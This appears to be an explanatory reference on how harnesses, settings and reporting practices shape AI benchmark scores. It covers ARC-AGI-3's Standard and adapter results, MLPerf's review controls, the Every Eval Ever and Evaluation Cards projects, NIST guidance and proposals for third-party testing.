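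Under the Standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation, and it ran each setting only once.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It still scored only 98.6%, so extra efficiency on one level evidently can't make up for a poor result on another.

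### Which model leads

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Standard scores below and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation published on 4 December. The adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, an overview table that doesn't name the harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the table's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

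| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 10.9 points below Claude Fable 5.2 when both use the Standard harness, and 2.3 points above it when both use the adapter. Comparing Astra's adapter score with Fable's Standard score puts Astra 18.8 points ahead. All of these scores are official. Zvi Mowshowitz's November post "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" listed Fable at 79% on the Standard harness, which wouldn't change the order.

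Even the Standard lead is less certain than it looks. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a series of posts about an earlier model, puts the number of hidden games at 55. If the games are a random sample of similar ones, the formula used for GPQA Diamond gives an upper limit on the standard error of each score:

GPT-6.2 Astra: √(0.703 × 0.297 / 55) = 6.2 points

Claude Fable 5.2: √(0.812 × 0.188 / 55) = 5.3 points

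The combined standard error is at most 8.1 points, so the lead is at least 1.3 standard errors. Both models played the same games, so a paired analysis might well show a clear lead.

ARC Prize's overview table also makes progress over time look faster than it was. The same column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The first is a Standard score and the second an adapter score. Assuming that the Standard harness did not change in between, the difference splits into two parts:

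99.95 − 7.78 = (99.95 − 62.7) + (62.7 − 7.78)

92.2 points ≈ 37.3 from the harness + 54.9 from the model

A gain of 54.9 points in two months is still remarkable. But the foundation promises in its policy to label the harness for each result, and it should do so in its overview table too. OpenAI's launch announcement also didn't name the harness in the sentence saying that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day.

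### Should a model keep its reasoning?

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness mainly because a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Another advantage is that researchers can read the notes. ARC Prize could see GPT-6 Astra inventing a compact shorthand for the rules of each game, but it cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

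When it launched the benchmark, the foundation also wanted to exclude cleverness that came from human engineers. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is good evidence against harnesses built for particular games, but little evidence against the adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about the puzzle, and GPT-6 Astra got its 99.9% on games that OpenAI had not seen.

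OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. The comparison with people supports this argument. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and models the same testing procedure, but the human testers could remember their reasoning from earlier moves. A person who had to rely on brief notes would probably need more actions too.

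A minimal interface may offer more features for one company's models than for another's. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. MiniMax made a similar complaint about an OpenAI interface that drops reasoning.

The adapter has the same weakness as a developer's own scaffold, because its scores reflect both the model and the company's software. ARC Prize is right to publish both kinds of score, although neither isolates the model completely. The Standard score depends partly on how well a model takes notes, but it is currently more useful for ranking the leading models because their adapter scores are all close to 100%.

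The July dispute also involved different sets of games. The Decoder's headline presented OpenAI's result as a claim to beat Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists at 30.16%. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, and Opus 5's score from hidden ones. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the hidden games, but GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. If its new score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been:

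38.3 × (7.8 / 13.3) = 22.5%

That would have left Sol behind Opus 5. If ARC Prize's expectation had held instead, Sol would have been ahead, so the published figures weren't enough to determine which model was ahead.

### What ARC Prize checks

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs the official tests itself, on games it doesn't publish. It has to send the games to AI companies' servers to test their models, so it requires the companies not to keep the data. It calls this set "semi-private" because some of it may leak anyway. It reserves a more restricted set mainly for a competition that anyone can enter. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but Tufa Labs' system was tested on different games and had to run offline.

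The policy also covers conflicts of interest. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies and discloses them. Staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it, and sponsors can't delay or edit results. A panel of three academics reviews the policy, but not each result. If someone games the test, the foundation can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the offender.

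ARC Prize doesn't always follow its published rules. Its policy caps each run on the semi-private games at $10,000, but all 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost more, the cheapest $17,332. The foundation may have made an exception or failed to update the page. Readers need to know which, because a model that has to stop at the cap may score lower than one that can continue.

The rules can also prevent a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required data retention, which would have exposed the hidden tasks. Scores for the model on the two older ARC-AGI benchmarks have since appeared, but its ARC-AGI-3 entry is still blank.

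Keeping official results comparable over time is expensive too. Around June 2026, ARC Prize changed the standard prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward. Earlier scores came from a prompt that encouraged note-taking less, and ARC Prize would have to pay for new runs to remove that difference.

ARC Prize has less control outside its own leaderboard. It recognises only scores from its own hidden tests as verified, and only makers of verified systems may display its badge. Other results can go on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported and come from the public games. ARC Prize asks people who publish their own scores elsewhere to state which games they used and that the result is unverified.

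A headline can leave out whether the benchmark's maintainer produced the result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* advertises a software company's own result, and ARC Prize's table lists the same figure for GPT-6. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone that ARC Prize, the maintainer, produced only the one in its table. Florida's law is stricter, since it bars a college outside the state's course numbering system from recording its courses as if the college belonged to it.

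### How MLPerf controls an official result

MLPerf measures the speed of a computing system, not the ability of a model. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Its inference tests, which run a trained model, often measure how many requests the system handles per second. Chip makers and cloud companies use the results to sell hardware.

Each main MLPerf suite has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone must use a model equivalent to MLCommons' reference model, so differences in results come from the hardware and software used to run it. In the open division, companies may change the model or the method, which allows new ideas but makes the results harder to compare. Official results are labeled with their division.

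A system could also get faster by using cruder arithmetic that makes the model less accurate. MLCommons therefore sets a minimum accuracy for closed inference tests, often 99% of the reference model's. ResNet-50, an image classifier that served as a test model for years, had a reference accuracy of 76.46%:

0.99 × 76.46% = 75.70%

A system qualifies if it classifies 75.8% of the images correctly but not if it classifies 75.6% correctly, however fast it is. The targets differ between tests and can change between rounds.

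The review works roughly like this:

1. Companies submit their results, logs and code by a common deadline.
2. They then inspect one another's submissions, before publication, and raise objections.
3. A committee rules on the objections. Companies may have to correct or withdraw a result.
4. MLCommons publishes the accepted results together, along with the code.

MLCommons can also audit a submission, which may involve checking it on the company's hardware. But rivals do much of the checking, and they have the expertise and a strong motive to find mistakes. Their interests could distort the process if they all benefited from the same loose rule.

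MLCommons also controls the MLPerf trademark. A company may publish an MLPerf result from outside the official rounds, but it must say that MLCommons has not verified it. Anyone who cites an official result must identify the version, division and entry. These conditions apply to use of the name itself, whereas ARC Prize's badge rules don't stop anyone from putting "ARC-AGI-3" in a headline.

Participants pay fees, but the larger expense is probably the engineers who prepare and defend a submission. These costs make it harder for small companies to take part, while large companies can spend months tuning their software for the reference models. The rules forbid software that detects the benchmark and behaves differently, but a company can still make a well-known model run unusually fast. A customer with a different model may get a smaller speedup.

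### Which controls would work for model benchmarks

The trademark condition would be the easiest to copy. A maintainer could require every score published under the benchmark's name to include the version, the harness and, where it applies, the word "unverified". Companies could still ignore the rule, and a small nonprofit may not want to sue them. But most companies also want official results, so the threat of exclusion might be enough to make them comply.

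A maintainer could also adopt a version of the accuracy requirement and refuse to publish a score if more than, say, 1% of requests failed or 1% of answers were unreadable. This rule would have blocked GPT-5.4's 0.3% score on SecEval, where the service rejected every request. It wouldn't have detected the lost reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, since the model could answer normally and still play badly.

Review by rivals could catch that kind of problem. OpenAI found it by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, but only after ARC Prize had published the official score. A review of the harness and the logs from public games could have raised the issue earlier. It would have to be quick, because ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 within 76 days, while MLPerf's main suites have rounds about twice a year.

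Rivals couldn't inspect everything in a model benchmark, because some questions have to stay hidden. MLPerf can publish its test data because a chip doesn't score higher by storing the answers, and reviewers can check the code for attempts to exploit known inputs. An AI model may have learned the answers in training, and its developer's rivals can't inspect it to find out.

The closed division is even harder for ARC Prize to copy. MLCommons can require everyone to run the same model because it is comparing the machines. On ARC-AGI-3, people want to compare the models themselves, and each company has trained its own to work with particular tools and a particular kind of memory. Even if ARC Prize gives every model the same interface, it can't ensure that their training has prepared them equally well to use it.

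## Reading the settings behind a score: what developers disclose and what it settles

MLCommons can answer many questions about an MLPerf result because it sets the rules and publishes the code. But most scores for AI models appear in developers' own reports, where readers see only the run settings the developer chose to disclose. Those settings are the closest thing AI has to a course outline. A reader can compare two sets of them to find a different prompt, scaffold or time limit, much as a registrar compares two outlines to find a missing topic.

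A registrar comparing course outlines learns more than a reader comparing benchmark settings. If one outline leaves out regression, the registrar knows that the student hasn't studied it. A reader who sees that one model had three times as much memory as another knows that the setups differ, but not how many points the extra memory added.

### Where 40 model reports got their comparison scores

Developers of open-weight models usually compare a new model with rivals in its technical report. Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 of these reports in *The novelty exposed* and recorded where the rivals' scores came from.

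| What the report did | Reports out of 40 | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the comparison models under one setup | 8 | 0.77 |
| Took some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 | 0.73 |
| Included an evaluation by a third party | 8 | 0.75 |

The coding table marks another 20 reports as "mixed" on the first question, which presumably means that they reran some rivals and not others.

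The sample came from Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library for running open models. On 13 November 2026 the library contained 171 language-model architectures. The documentation for 80 of them linked no paper, and the other 91 linked 82 papers in total. Türkoğlu kept the 64 papers that named the model, dated from 2020 or later and covered more than one component, then drew 40 at random, spread across the years.

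Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded every report separately and gave a quotation and page number for each answer. A script checked that each quotation appeared in the report, but not that it supported the answer. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No person has checked the coding yet.

Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. On whether a report reran its rivals, the coders agreed on 34 of the 40 reports, or 85%. The published figures imply that chance alone would give about 35%:

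(0.85 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.77

That is fairly good agreement, but Grok's output still determined six of the 40 cases, so the true count could differ from eight by a few. Only ten of the 40 cases are from 2025, but they include four of the eight reports. Developers may be getting better at this, though the numbers are too small to tell.

The study doesn't cover closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, and it leaves out the 80 architectures with no linked paper, which are the least documented. Copying a score isn't necessarily careless, since a developer may have no way to run a rival's model. Türkoğlu asks developers to mark which scores they copied, which would take almost no effort and let readers know which rows of a table to distrust.

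### Every Eval Ever: one record for each run

Even when developers disclose their settings, they put them in footnotes, appendices, code and blog posts. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each evaluation run and a public database of these records.

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether that was the model's developer or someone else |
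| Model | Which model it was, and the service or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Temperature, number of samples and similar settings |
| Results | The score, its possible range, whether higher is better, and any margin of error |
| Individual answers (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each question |

By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research later put the total at about 230,000 and estimated that rerunning those tests would cost up to $370,000. The estimate excludes agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost far more.

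The database accepts incomplete records, which was probably necessary because a strict rule would have excluded nearly everything. On average across the 31 result formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% named the platform that served the model. When every record counts equally, 98% don't name the platform, so the formats that supply most of the records must be the ones that omit it.

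Accepted records can't be overwritten. When two scores conflict, as they did for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, both stay in the database with whatever settings are known.

Sometimes a good record settles a conflict by itself. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs average the model's error over tokens and others over words. Batzner and colleagues give two values for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The total error is identical, and the two figures imply about 1.28 tokens for every word. A reader who knows this ratio can convert one into the other:

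5.47^1.28 ≈ 8.8

Most settings don't allow this kind of conversion. No formula converts a score with 175,000 characters of memory into a score with a summary of the whole conversation, because the model would have made different moves with the summary.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the answers, question by question, with the official records. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and random sampling could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, one model's official answers were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced text and earned some credit. A third test couldn't be compared because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same recipe picked different questions. The researchers found all these problems from the records, but without details of how a model was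 served, readers can't always identify the cause.

### Evaluation Cards and the 5% rule

A database of settings is of little use to someone who doesn't know which settings matter. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore built a website, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that reads records from Every Eval Ever, adds information about the benchmarks, and shows warnings next to the scores. They based the design on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with people who run or use evaluations.

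One warning appears when scores for the same model on the same benchmark are too far apart:

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

The site applies the rule to scores from one party under different setups, and again to scores from different parties. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the lowest published score is 84.7%, from the results site LLM Stats, and the highest is 98.9%, from Artificial Analysis:

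(98.9 − 84.7) / (100 − 0) = 0.142

The difference is 14.2% of the scale, so the site shows a warning. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, 85.7% and 84.5%, differ by 1.2% of the scale, which would not trigger one. Dividing by the length of the scale makes the rule work for other kinds of score. On a scale from 0 to 10, it flags any difference above half a point.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold ignores chance. One reasoning model's scores, described earlier, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across 64 runs of GPQA Diamond with identical settings. Two such runs would differ by more than 5 points about one time in eight, and the rule would flag a difference that no setting had caused. The rule would also miss the 3.8-point difference between the scores OpenAI and Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is more than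 enough to reorder the leading models.

The rule can only work when at least two scores exist. Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the collection, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, the rule flagged 94 of 181 groups, or 52%. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party. The 52% is more useful because it measures how often organisations' scores disagree when a reader can compare them. It comes from a small and unrepresentative part of the collection, so it shouldn't be applied to published scores in general.

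Some of the disagreements may not come from settings. In the largest example from Reuel and colleagues, Hugging Face reports 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example doesn't specify one, so the two scores may belong to different models. Hugging Face's later leaderboard also rescaled MMLU-Pro scores so that guessing earned zero, which would turn a raw 28.8% into 20.9%. The software that matches names across sources was right for 98% of a sample of models but only 77% of benchmarks, so a tool meant to catch false comparisons can also create them by matching results that share only a name.

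### How often settings were missing

Evaluation Cards also checks whether a record contains enough settings for someone to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the check covers only two, the temperature and the maximum output length. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of them. Agent benchmarks need further details, such as the limits on the agent, which none of the agent results included.

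For 180 pairs where both the developer and an outside party had reported a score, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them. The zero probably understates what developers disclosed, because the collection takes many scores from leaderboards and tables and may have missed settings explained in a footnote or system card. Anthropic, for example, described its sampling settings for Claude Mythos Preview's cyber tests.

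A record that passes this check can still leave out the settings that matter most, such as reasoning effort or, on ARC-AGI-3, the harness.

### Disclose, rerun or link

People who want comparable scores have three main options.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the settings and let readers judge | Whether two setups differ, and in what way | How many points the difference is worth |
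| Rerun the models under one setup | The gap between the models in that setup | The gap in any other setup |
| Link scores statistically | A model's rough position across many benchmarks | Whether a small lead comes from the model or its setup |

Suppose a developer reports 62% for its new model A and copies a score of 60% for its rival B. The notes reveal that A had a longer time limit. A careful reader now knows not to trust the 2-point lead, but can't say whether it should be larger, smaller or negative. Someone then reruns B with A's time limit and gets 63%. The difference splits into the two parts introduced at the start of this reference:

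62 − 60 = (62 − 63) + (63 − 60)

2 = −1 + 3

The longer limit raised B's score by 3 points, and A scores 1 point lower than B when both have it. The reader could not have worked this out from even complete notes. Chance could still explain the 1-point gap.

Rerunning two models under one setup doesn't show whether they would rank the same way under another. Testing both models under two different limits takes four runs, and each additional setting with two options doubles the number of runs.

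Readers also can't compare scores that nobody publishes. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for scores from 12 organisations that the Indian government supports and found no standard results for ten of them in the areas they studied. Sarvam-105B, the best-documented Indian model, has a published MMLU score of 90.6%, but developers no longer publish MMLU scores for any of the four leading foreign models chosen for comparison. On ARC-AGI-3, the Indian models are the ones with no score. A government that read these missing scores as evidence of weak models could cut funding for the wrong reason.

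### What a statistical link does with a difference in settings

Ho and colleagues built their single scale precisely because models often have no benchmark in common. Their formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), can be turned around to show what a different scaffold does to a model's estimated capability:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose a benchmark has a slope α of 3, and a better scaffold raises a model's score from 60% to 66%. The model's apparent capability rises by:

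ln(0.66 / 0.34) / 3 − ln(0.60 / 0.40) / 3 = 0.221 − 0.135 = 0.086

That is about two months of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured for the best models. They require at least four benchmarks per model, and with four similar ones, favourable settings on one would raise the overall estimate by only about a quarter as much, or 0.02 units. Averaging helps much less if a developer used favourable settings on all of them.

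The formula also can't represent a change in ranking between benchmarks. As long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher C gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark. Entering MMLU's original code and EleutherAI's old harness as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, would let the formula adjust for the harness being harder overall. It would still predict the same order on both, whereas LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B ranked in opposite orders on the two.

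Such cases show up as errors in the fit. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. That is plausible, but the formula can't be used to tell whether a model is specialized or was tested with a setup that happened to suit it.

### Official guidance in 2026

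The US standards institute, NIST, has so far relied on voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from organisations that run evaluations and people who use the reports, such as procurement specialists.

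NIST has also published statistical advice in AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced it, warned that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misjudge uncertainty. NIST's preferred method, which it tested on 22 models and three benchmarks, estimates how difficult each question is and how much different sources of variation contribute to the results. This helps account for chance, which the 5% rule ignores.

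The most specific advice on settings is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and it wrote the document for third-party evaluators. Its rule for comparisons has two parts:

- Evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way.
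- Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. A test of what a model can do at its best may need a prompt that suits that model.

This division is sensible because a different prompt can sometimes make a comparison fairer, as it did for Claude 3 on HELM, but a different scorer never can, since it changes what counts as a right answer.

The network asks evaluators to record much more than Evaluation Cards checks for. Its list includes the sampling settings, reasoning effort, the company that served the model, whether safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the exact version of the code. The network mostly leaves agent tests to other documents, although agent tests have the most settings to record.

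Evaluators should also compare a few early results with the developer's published score and investigate any large discrepancy. This could catch a broken setup, such as the service that rejected all of GPT-5.4's requests on SecEval. It won't catch much else if early experiments use only two to five questions, as suggested, because a single answer then moves the score by at least 20 points. The check could also introduce a bias. An evaluator who investigates only when a score is below the developer's will tend to confirm or exceed the developer's figures.

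### Moving the tests to third parties

A proposal from 2026 would take the benchmark scores in release announcements out of developers' hands:

1. At least a week before release, the developer gives an outside tester access to a nearly final version of the model and lists the evaluations it wants.
2. The tester runs them all with a standard method. If the developer prefers its own scaffold, the tester runs that too and reports both scores.
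3. The tester publishes the results when the model comes out.

Ideally, the testers would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and AI companies would have no seats on their boards. The model is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars in Europe since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars.

The proposal would address the conflict of interest better than disclosure can. A developer that runs its own tests can try several setups and publish the best result, but an outside tester who has promised to publish can't quietly drop a bad result. Reporting two scores would also give readers the same choice that ARC Prize's two harnesses give them.

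The most obvious objection is cost. One official run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and a release table may have dozens of rows. The network's guidance states that third-party evaluators are often short of resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A company that spends billions on computing could easily pay, but the tester would then depend financially on the companies it tests. Spreading the funding would reduce that dependence but not remove it.

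Access is harder to arrange. The tester needs the model before the public has it, and can't easily confirm that the released version is the one it tested. The developer also wants to keep an unreleased model confidential, while the benchmark's maintainer has hidden questions to protect. ARC Prize and Anthropic could not agree on data retention for Claude Fable 5, which had already been announced.

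Outside testers may also get less out of a model than its developer would. Drawing out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation, takes repeated experiments with prompts, tools and reasoning effort, and a week is a short time for that. The developer has had months and knows which tools it trained the model to use. A low score from an outside tester may therefore reflect a weak setup.

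Good elicitation also uses up questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tuning the setup on one set of questions and reporting results on another, so that the setup isn't fitted to the test. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final result. On GPQA Diamond, 25% is about 50 of the 198 questions. For a model that scores 77%, the standard error doubles:

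√(0.77 × 0.23 / 50) = 0.060, or 6 points instead of 3

The tester would get a fairer but much less precise picture of what the model can do. Benchmarks with thousands of questions can absorb the loss of precision, and according to the guidance they don't need such a large share for tuning. But most agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. Also running the developer's own scaffold, as the proposal allows, is a less demanding way to guard against weak elicitation.

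Some outside testing of this kind is under way or planned in detail. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme, AITE, that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. *Position*, a paper arguing that AI shouldn't be its own judge, describes PeerBench, a system in which a community would supervise tests on a changing stock of hidden questions and release the details later. Its creators intend it to work alongside open benchmarks.

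Hidden questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but testers can still choose different settings. Two independent testers can therefore disagree, as HELM and OLMES did by 7.4 points on Mistral 7B's MMLU score. Third-party testing would help most if the testers also agreed on a setup for each benchmark, or published enough individual answers for others to find out why their scores differ.
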